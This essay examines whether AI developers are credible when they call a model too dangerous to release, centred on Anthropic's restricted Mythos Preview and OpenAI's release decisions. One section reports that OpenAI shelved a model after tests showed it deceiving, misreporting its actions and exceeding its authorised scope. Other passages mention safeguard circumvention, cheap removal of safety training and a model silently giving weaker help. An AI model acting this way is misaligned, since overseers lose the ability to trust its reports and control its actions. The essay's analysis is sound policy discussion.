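# Withholding AI models as "too dangerous": is it credible when only the developer is to be trusted?

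## What it means to withhold a model, and the argument at issue

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plan to offer it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The question is whether people outside the company have good reason to believe the model was too dangerous to release to the public, when Anthropic made that judgement itself, kept the model for its own use and chose who else could use it.

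A developer withholds a model when it finishes the model but does not offer it to the general public. The developer may still run the model and share it with partners it chooses. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for some months, and it may soon spread. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some of the debate at the two companies is about keeping future models entirely in-house.

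### The range of release choices

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it behaves. Someone with the file and enough computing power can run, study, alter and share the model, while someone who can only send requests to the developer's computers gets only answers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, built a theory of release on this difference. Software is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let others use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information.

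Shevlane's "structured access" is any arrangement that limits what users may do with a model and stops them from escaping the limits by modifying or rebuilding it. The limits do little without this protection, since a user who can retrain a model can train away its refusals. Leaving something out of a publication also works badly. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not run the chatbot until they found a substitute for the missing code, and after that nothing limited how they used it.

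The broader terms for describing release come from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. At several of these levels, the developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Four steps matter most for an argument about withholding.

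| Step | Who can use the model | Who can inspect its workings | Who can copy it | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and systems | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Restricted access | Approved organisations, on set conditions | The developer, and any outsiders it admits | The developer | Yes, user by user |
| General access | Any paying or registered user | The developer, and any outsiders it admits | The developer, though users can train imitations on the outputs | Yes, for everyone at once |
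| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Anyone | No |

Internal deployment is easy to overlook because, as Solaiman notes, outsiders may not know that a fully closed model exists. The developer can still use such a model heavily, including for work on the next one. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index.

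Under restricted access, the developer keeps the model's weights and approved organisations send it requests. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it made access conditional on meeting its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This control is imperfect, because approved users can share passwords or screens. It is much weaker once the weights themselves leave the developer. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

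General access usually comes with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring intended to stop dangerous uses. A developer can also withdraw general access after granting it. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards and of the same class as Mythos Preview, on sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling the model for every customer to comply. The Fable line has since returned. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, the first with safeguards for general use and the second for vetted organisations. Anthropic now mainly withholds the freedom to use the model without those safeguards.

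Open weights differ in kind. They come "with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), because anyone can download, copy and alter the file indefinitely. They are not fully open source, since the training data and code often stay private and outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer can no longer do with a downloaded copy: monitor its use, limit the rate of use, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

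In a staged release, the developer moves along this range gradually. It widens access by model size, capability or user group, and watches for harm between steps.

### The argument in four premises

A danger claim is a developer's statement that general access to a particular model would cause serious harm. Getting from there to the conclusion that the developer should decide who has the model takes several more steps, and critics complain that companies leave them unstated. Written out, the argument runs:

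1. General access to the model would cause serious harm.
2. Holding the model back prevents or delays that harm.
3. The developer will hold the model and use it safely.
4. No outside body could check the developer, or share the decision, as well as the developer can decide by itself.

Therefore the developer alone should decide who uses the model.

Premises 3 and 4 together make up the sole-trust premise. Anthropic does not assert it, and some of the company's published statements conflict with it. Its April announcement suggested that an independent body might in time be the best place for the cybersecurity work, though not that such a body should decide who gets the model. Its June statement said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process. But critics infer the premise from Anthropic's conduct in April, when it chose the partners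 and set the conditions itself. "Alone" can also be an overstatement in practice. In June, a government with export-control powers overruled the company's decision to release Fable 5, three days after the launch and on grounds the company disputed.

Premise 1 needs to specify a date and a type of access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. This counts against the danger claim only if nothing changed in between. If the new safeguards work, general access could have been too dangerous in April and acceptable in June.

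Premise 2 depends mostly on the word "delays". Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Holding back one model could therefore only delay the spread of the ability by some months, and the value of that delay depends on how many flaws people repair in that time.

Even if both premises are true, premise 3 can be false. Suppose a model can break into hospital networks, and keeping it from the public keeps it from criminals for half a year. The developer's security may still be too weak to stop a thief from copying the weights, or its staff may run the model unmonitored on internal work. Premise 4 can be false even if the developer is careful, because a government institute with the same access might judge the danger just as well and have no product to sell. Anthropic's own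 account of the Fable launch is evidence that outsiders can do at least part of this work. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined the company's teams in attacking the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, before the public release.

So even good proof that a model is dangerous doesn't settle whether its developer can be trusted with it. If anything, a greater danger is a stronger reason to want a second opinion. Nor would a developer's failure to keep the model safely show that the public should have it, since the alternatives include finding a better keeper and not keeping such a model at all.

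### A weak and a strong claim to trust

A modest version of the trust claim is hard to deny. When training ends, somebody has to decide what happens to the model, and the developer is the only one who has it and knows it best. Solaiman agrees that the developer has this knowledge, but adds that understanding a system's effects takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has. For example, an AI company may know that its model can write an exploit (working code that uses a flaw to break into or damage a system), but it has no special insight into how fast hospitals install fixes for such flaws.

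The weak version supports withholding a model provisionally, because a developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but one that wrongly publishes the weights can never get them back. The drawback is that people who would have used the model well go without it while the developer keeps using it. But the weak version gives the developer no reason to turn away inspectors or to keep the final say.

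The strong version of the argument is that only the developer can be trusted. This is hard to show because it requires evidence both that the developer is safe and that every feasible outside arrangement would do worse. Shevlane favours controlled access but does not think the developer has to control it; governments or independent civil-society bodies could set the standards for who gets which capabilities. Toh and Jain compare three options and prefer an independent evaluation body. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result, while regulators have authority but tend to classify slowly and coarsely. On that comparison, the developer's advantage is speed, which matters a lot in the first weeks and less with each month after.

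### Two senses of "credible"

Calling a danger claim credible can mean that it is likely to be true or that outsiders have good reason to believe it. One can hold without the other, since a developer may be right about a flaw that it cannot describe without helping attackers, or may support a false claim with an impressive demonstration.

On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) uses the Greek words *logos* for claims that people can interrogate and *mythos* for claims that they receive, and it treats the model's name as an instruction to receive. The distinction is a good one, but the inference from the name is fanciful, and branding is a poor basis for judging a claim of danger.

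The programmer Simon Willison is an outsider who did examine the claim. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he believed the company anyway. He had heard maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used pieces of free software, describe a sudden flood of AI-made bug reports that were real and often good. He also looked up one of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, in the operating system OpenBSD. He found the repair, dated 25 March 2026, and traced it to the line of code it changed. The surrounding code was 27 years old, as the company had said. Willison had good reasons to believe Anthropic, but they have limits. His check confirms one old flaw and its repair, and the maintainers were talking about AI tools in general.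 Neither shows that general access to this model would have caused serious harm.

Outsiders had nothing to check other statements against. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that, it later said, testers had been attacking for weeks. Outsiders reading the two announcements could not tell whether the last tests had gone well in those seven days or the earlier wording had been loose.

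The strong claim to trust undermines the developer's credibility. If no outside body can check the developer, outsiders must rely on its word and whatever indirect evidence they can gather, both about the danger and about the developer's conduct. The danger claim might still be true, but the more firmly a company insists that it alone can judge, the less reason others have to agree. The weak version avoids this problem because it lets others check the first decision afterwards.

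There are four positions on the argument. The developers, and sympathisers such as Willison, think general access would help attackers before defenders could repair their systems, and that the benefits of restricting access for a time outweigh the drawbacks. Cynics say that danger claims serve the seller, either by advertising the product or by inviting governments to shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) sets out this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* in order to reject it. Opponents of private authority object that a company with something to sell and nobody to answer to should not make this decision, however honest it is. Shevlane raises this objection against his own proposal. Advocates of wider release use the danger claim to argue against private use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model should help to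 build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, sums up the reasoning: a developer that cannot make a model safe enough for the public certainly should not be using it to build the next one.

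## The developers' case for holding a model back

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at breaking into software to its skill at writing software. In the weeks before the announcement, the company used it to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic reported that the model found thousands, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in FFmpeg, video software used in many other programs, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete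 control of a machine.

The biggest jump was in writing exploits. Willison quotes Anthropic's figures for one experiment with the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the tests, said the model could combine three, four or five flaws, each of little use alone, into one sophisticated attack. If so, maintainers can no longer safely leave minor flaws for later. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own model.

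Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the announcement, gives these abilities as the main reason for refusing general access. The company instead offered restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. The terms limited all of them to cybersecurity work.

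Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its own model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also promised a public report within 90 days. It published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that were still unfixed. These short codes reveal nothing about a text but let its author prove later that the text existed when the hash was published.

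Anthropic intended the refusal to be temporary. Its stated goal was to let users deploy models of this class safely and at scale, for cybersecurity and everything else they are good at. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these first on a new Opus model that posed less risk.

Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Under the policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even under general access. The danger Anthropic claims therefore comes almost entirely from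 cyberattacks. It claims that these could severely damage economies, public safety and national security, which is well short of the existential threats that the policy mainly addresses.

The footnote helps Anthropic's case, since the company held back a product that its own rules would have let it sell. But it also means that the company decided without a published threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the policy which future models Anthropic would hold back, and they have no standard for checking its decision on this one.

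### The argument for a head start

The argument starts from the fact that finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A maintainer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it can give the model the same request and use the same answer. Anthropic therefore couldn't release the ability for defense without also releasing it for attack, and could only choose who got access first.

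Early access matters because defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works today, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck in cybersecurity. Outside the programme, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports when Willison quoted him in April. If everyone had received Mythos Preview at once, attackers could have started using their results the same day, while defenders were still sorting theirs. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme's aim as giving defenders a "head start".

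A head start of a few months would not give defenders time to finish. Anthropic itself wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI abilities would advance substantially within months. The company therefore began with code that many others depend on, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. It estimated in June that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with a small group, and a better one than the members' trustworthiness. But everyone else has to wait for repairs to reach them, and cannot use the model to scan their own less common software in the meantime.

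Release is also hard to reverse, especially with open weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the delay of a downloadable model by writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Anthropic could have withdrawn general access to Mythos Preview to prevent further exploits, but people would have kept any they had already obtained.

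Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Suppose a small software firm would have found a flaw with the model in April, but a criminal finds it by hand in May. The firm has lost its chance to fix the flaw first. The developers' case holds only if the irreversible harm from release would be much larger than the harm from waiting. That is plausible if the model really does write exploits nearly as easily as it finds flaws, but much less plausible if it only finds them.

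If safeguards had been ready, the choice might have been unnecessary. But a filter for cyberattacks has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones that look similar, without letting attackers through or blocking so much that the model becomes useless to the people it is supposed to benefit. Anthropic called making safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". This argument for holding a model back lasts only until adequate safeguards are ready, and the company put a version with safeguards on general sale in June.

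OpenAI's conduct later in the year suggests the same. On 3 September 2026 it broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model, suitably equipped, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. That is close to what Anthropic had said of Mythos Preview. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model anyway. So a developer can accept that a model is dangerous and still decide against withholding it, if it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

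The last step in the argument is that the developer sees the evidence before anyone else. Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model, and during that time few people outside the company knew there was a decision to make.

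Many of the partners, however, had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement, and outside groups, including government organisations, had tested it for cyber and other risks. Seeing the evidence first explains why Anthropic made the first decision, but not why it should make the later ones, once others had seen the evidence too.

The case persuaded some people with no stake in the programme. Willison, who regretted not being among the trusted partners, thought the risks credible and extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, because it did not know how a machine that produced text on demand would affect the world, and the model turned out to be harmless. The fear about Mythos Preview was specific, that a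 general release would have given anyone with a credit card "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits". The comparison favours Anthropic if somebody tests that fear, because a specific fear is easier to test than a general one.

Endorsements from the partners are weaker evidence because the partners received early access. Even so, JPMorganChase's statement was more reserved than one might expect. When Anthropic announced the project, Pat Opet, the bank's chief information security officer, called it a "unique, early-stage opportunity" and said the bank would take a rigorous and independent approach to deciding how to proceed.

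### When the model itself is the hazard

OpenAI gave a different kind of reason in September, when it confirmed on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

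The tests behind this decision concerned the model's conduct. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) gives more detail from Jain's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

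Part of the problem came from the model's persistence, which was also a selling point. OpenAI wanted a model that could do more complex work with less help, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports its explanation that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks. When a restriction blocks a persistent assistant, it may look for a way around it, which the user who assigned the task may not have intended.

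News outlets disagreed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that it could still launch later. OpenAI instead moved on to the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and made it generally available (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the withdrawal.

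Misuse by customers cannot have been the main worry, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three and a half weeks earlier despite its ability to attack software, relying on safeguards to prevent abuse. Filters on user requests help little when the request is innocent but the model goes wrong in carrying it out.

The premise that only the developer can be trusted matters much less to OpenAI's decision than to Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's decision depended on the belief that the company and its chosen partners would use the model well and that some strangers would use it badly. If the company were no more reliable than the strangers, the argument would fail. OpenAI's decision did not depend on comparing users, since a model that oversteps its permissions will do so for careful and careless users alike. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open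 AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, likened the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker can keep such a car off the market without claiming to be the only safe driver.

Keeping a model like GPT-6.1 Astra from customers removes only part of the danger, because the developer's own systems are exposed to the same behaviour. In an account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI warned that a misaligned model with advanced cyber skills could do harm even without a malicious user, during internal development as well as in outside use. Jain similarly said of GPT-6.1 that the company wanted development to be safe for its own staff and systems as well as for customers.

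OpenAI had recently paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after an incident in which its agents acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman's reason for acting in August: the company had always promised to do so if abilities outstripped the pace of safety work. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The two leading developers had looked at broadly similar risks and reached different conclusions about their own reliability, and outsiders had little basis for choosing between them.

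A developer can therefore justify using such a model privately by showing that it can contain the model, with network controls, monitoring, and a way to stop it quickly. Good intentions matter less, so a cynical company with a sealed test environment is a better place for GPT-6.1 Astra than a well-meaning company with a leaky one.

The decision still depends on trusting OpenAI, which set the standard, chose the tests, ran them and announced the result. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that a company would stop a release on safety grounds, but he wanted independent oversight and did not think such choices should depend solely on a voluntary process. Baronchelli thought the decision was right but said the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

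Secrecy about a model overstepping its permissions is harder to defend than the secrecy around Mythos Preview. Anthropic had to hide the details of unfixed flaws because publishing them would have helped attackers. Disclosing how often a model overstepped its permissions, and under what conditions, would help them very little.

One model can also pose both kinds of danger. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. The 24-hour review in February was meant to address this risk by giving some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Trusting Anthropic with Mythos Preview therefore means trusting its ability to control the model as well as its staff, since staff of good character could still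 fail to control it.

### Do developers claim that only they can be trusted?

In their public statements, developers come close to denying that they alone can be trusted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) who might use powerful AI to seize power. After several kinds of state, he lists AI companies as a further tier of risk, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. He reasons that these companies control large data centres, train the strongest models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach enormous numbers of people every day. All of that is true of Anthropic. Amodei is writing about the abuse of power, and a company can also misjudge a release without bad intent. Still, nobody who holds his view can consistently ask the public to take a developer's trustworthiness for granted.

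Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations, which had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It acknowledged that its assessments of ability relied increasingly on subjective judgement, and it was not confident that it had found all the problems of this kind. It called it "alarming" that the world was on course for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. These admissions are an argument for having outsiders check the company's assessments.

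Anthropic expected in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Its Glasswing programme had about 200 members after that month's expansion, so it reached at most about one in a thousand of them. By the company's own account, nearly everyone it left out had a legitimate use for the model, but it could not yet serve them without also serving attackers.

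Anthropic's conduct, unlike its statements, shows that it trusted others to use the model but not to decide who else could. It gave outsiders access from the beginning and later expanded that access. Before the June expansion it consulted partners, security firms, open-source maintainers and the US government, but it picked the partners, wrote the security requirements and limited what members could do. In April it was already in talks with US officials about the model's abilities, and it offered to help governments assess the risks. The announcement contains no proposal that any of them should decide who gets access.

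Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, which is the dangerous part. Anthropic's own staff could use it for general work, and the company planned to keep monitoring how much the model contributed to its AI research. The claim that the model is dangerous cannot explain this difference, because a bank trusted to hunt for zero-day flaws would do no extra harm by also using the model to draft contracts. Anthropic might have limited partners to one purpose because computing power was scarce or because odd behaviour would be easier to spot, but those are reasons of convenience, unrelated to who is trustworthy.

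Much depended on Anthropic's restraint. Even thezvi, while defending the decision, observed that the company could in theory have used the exploits itself. Outsiders have no sign that it did, and good reasons to think it would not, since discovery would ruin a company that sells to banks and governments. Still, the public could not have objected to anything Anthropic did with the model in the six weeks between first internal use and the announcement, because people did not know the model existed.

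The charitable explanation is that no outside body was ready to make the decision in time. That is probably right for February and March, and it supports the modest claim that a developer should act first and let others review the decision afterwards. This explanation gets weaker as the months pass. On 6 October Anthropic opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Many more people could now apply to use the strongest models with fewer of the blocking filters, but Anthropic was still judging the applications six months after a decision it had justified by urgency.

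## The charge that danger claims serve the seller

### Altman's remark

The best-known version of the cynical view came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave an interview to the technology podcast Core Memory, which released it as *The Great Reset At OpenAI* on 21 April 2026, two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Altman said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. If they wanted "control of AI, just us, because we're the trustworthy people", he thought fear-based marketing was probably the most effective way to justify it. The wording comes from Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, which credits Business Insider. Core Memory's own notes list "The Mythos thing" among the episode's subjects.

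Altman was putting into words what he thought such people want, not quoting anyone at Anthropic. His wording of the premise that only the developer is to be trusted is blunter than any developer's. In the same answer, he granted that some of the justification was real and that there would be legitimate safety concerns.

He then compared Anthropic to a company that announces it has built a bomb, says it was about to drop it on your head, and offers you a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". Anthropic did pick its customers, but the comparison gets the price backwards, since Anthropic offered its partners $100 million worth of free usage. The bomb is also a poor comparison because the flaws were already in the partners' software, some for decades, and another company's model could have found them.

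Altman had a commercial reason to say this. The week before, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story rested on fear, restriction and control by a small elite. She also accused Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported the memo and disclosed that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, rejected Dresser's description and asked OpenAI's leaders to stop caricaturing their rival. Altman himself had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

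OpenAI was restricting some of its own models at the time. Five days before the episode, it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, for selected customers such as Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to do legitimate research and maintain strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September the model was still open only to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). That April, OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, but only to vetted defenders.

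OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, while Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations. Altman could fairly have criticised Anthropic for admitting too few, but not for choosing its users on safety grounds, since OpenAI did the same.

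### What Anthropic stood to gain

Publicity is the easiest gain to document. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* relays reports that, after the announcement, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned major banks about the new risks and the head of the International Monetary Fund was worried too. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, its comparison chart included Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not buy and which beat the new model on all 11 benchmarks where both had scores. Romero (2026), in *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*, asked why the company would tell the public about the model at all if only a few partners could use it. One innocent answer is that keeping such a model secret would have been worse, but that explains only the announcement and not the chart, which looks like ordinary marketing.

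Anthropic also uses danger in its advertising. A commercial it ran in July showed a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). Altman said he first took it for satire. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that engineers, corporate buyers and investors see such warnings as diligence, while the general public concludes that all AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's. Amodei instead attributed the public's hostility to a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in August. If Gioino is right, such warnings appeal most to the sort of organisation that joined Glasswing, but it is still an inference that Anthropic would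 hold back a product to get that effect.

The second possible gain is a high price for scarce access. Once their credits ran out, partners were to pay two and a half times the later price of Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Cynics can read the difference as a premium for exclusivity, but it could equally reflect the early model's running costs, which Anthropic has not disclosed. The free credits also averaged up to about $2 million per organisation, so many partners may have paid nothing for some time.

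Google and Amazon, both launch partners, had invested billions in Anthropic, and Amazon also supplies much of its computing. Critics infer that Anthropic was rewarding its friends. A list drawn up purely on security grounds would probably still have included both companies, because much of the world depends on their software and data centres. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, it was also apparently Amazon, despite its early access, that reported the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the government's order in June. None of this settles whether the selection was fair to those left out.

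According to Alexander, the motive cynics mention most often is influence over regulation. If a product is so dangerous that only a few large, well-connected companies can be trusted with it, the government may ban everyone else. Decker wrote in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* that Anthropic would gladly accept a government mandate that pushed more customers towards its product.

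Anthropic does try to influence policy. In June it repeated calls for a global pause in AI development, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Herbst's *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026) cites an October report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expected no regulation to pass for now, but hoped to shape the rules that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

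But the restrictions that followed the Mythos announcement fell on the companies that gave the warnings. The government's June order restricted Anthropic's newest models, and later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Regulatory capture normally burdens a company's competitors more than the company itself. Anthropic may have hoped for a result that favored it, but there is no direct evidence that it made the danger claim for that purpose.

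Alexander adds that the fear did not start with the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The survey is a good answer to the idea that companies invented the danger to win favourable laws, but it is less relevant to Mythos Preview. The researchers were judging AI's long-run future, while Anthropic's claim was about one model's ability to attack software.

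The claim that withholding a model protects it from copying has more support in Anthropic's own documents. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a process called distillation. According to Stratechery, Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that others, mostly in China, then turn into free alternatives. A model that only 50 vetted organisations can query is much harder to distil. Axios reported that when Fable 5 went on sale, it passed distillation requests to a weaker model, along with risky requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The same mechanism therefore protected both the public and the business.

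Anthropic went further with requests for help in building advanced language models. According to the system card, which Stratechery quotes, Fable 5 would give these users less effective help without telling them, in about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers without comparable safeguards. After an outcry, it switched to openly passing these requests to the weaker model. Stratechery concludes that Anthropic does not think anyone else should be building such models at all. The system card does not go that far, but the measure targeted a type of request, so it would also have affected a competitor with excellent safeguards.

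The dispute over copying continued in July, when Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open models, but Anthropic did not. In Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Amodei insists that the company never called for a ban and describes less capable open models as "a public good". This shows that Anthropic wants to slow some competitors and gives safety reasons for doing so. It is reasonable to suspect that the same wish influenced the decision in April, but no published document confirms it.

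Anthropic also had investors to impress. Fortune (2026) reported that in late May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion while promising a wide release of a Mythos model within weeks. In November it sold shares to the public. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) argues that talk of extinction leaves Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to maximize profit. The timing doesn't show what persuaded investors, which may have been the claim that the model was too powerful to sell or Anthropic's promise to sell it soon.

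### What it cost

By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic went two months without selling its best model to most of its customers. Outsiders cannot measure the lost sales, which may have been small. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays a theory that the model was so expensive to run that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a full launch until it signed new supply deals. Dresser also alleged in the memo that the company had bought too little computing power. Neither source is strong, since one passes on market talk and the other comes from a competitor. But if the theory is right, Anthropic gave up very little, because it could not have served the extra customers anyway.

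Some users were angry. Romero told his readers that the industry no longer needed them and that a "non-democratic era" of AI had begun. In May, Fortune described a mixed reception even for Opus 4.8, which customers could buy, after complaints about sloppy code from Anthropic's programming tool. It is not known how many customers left as a result.

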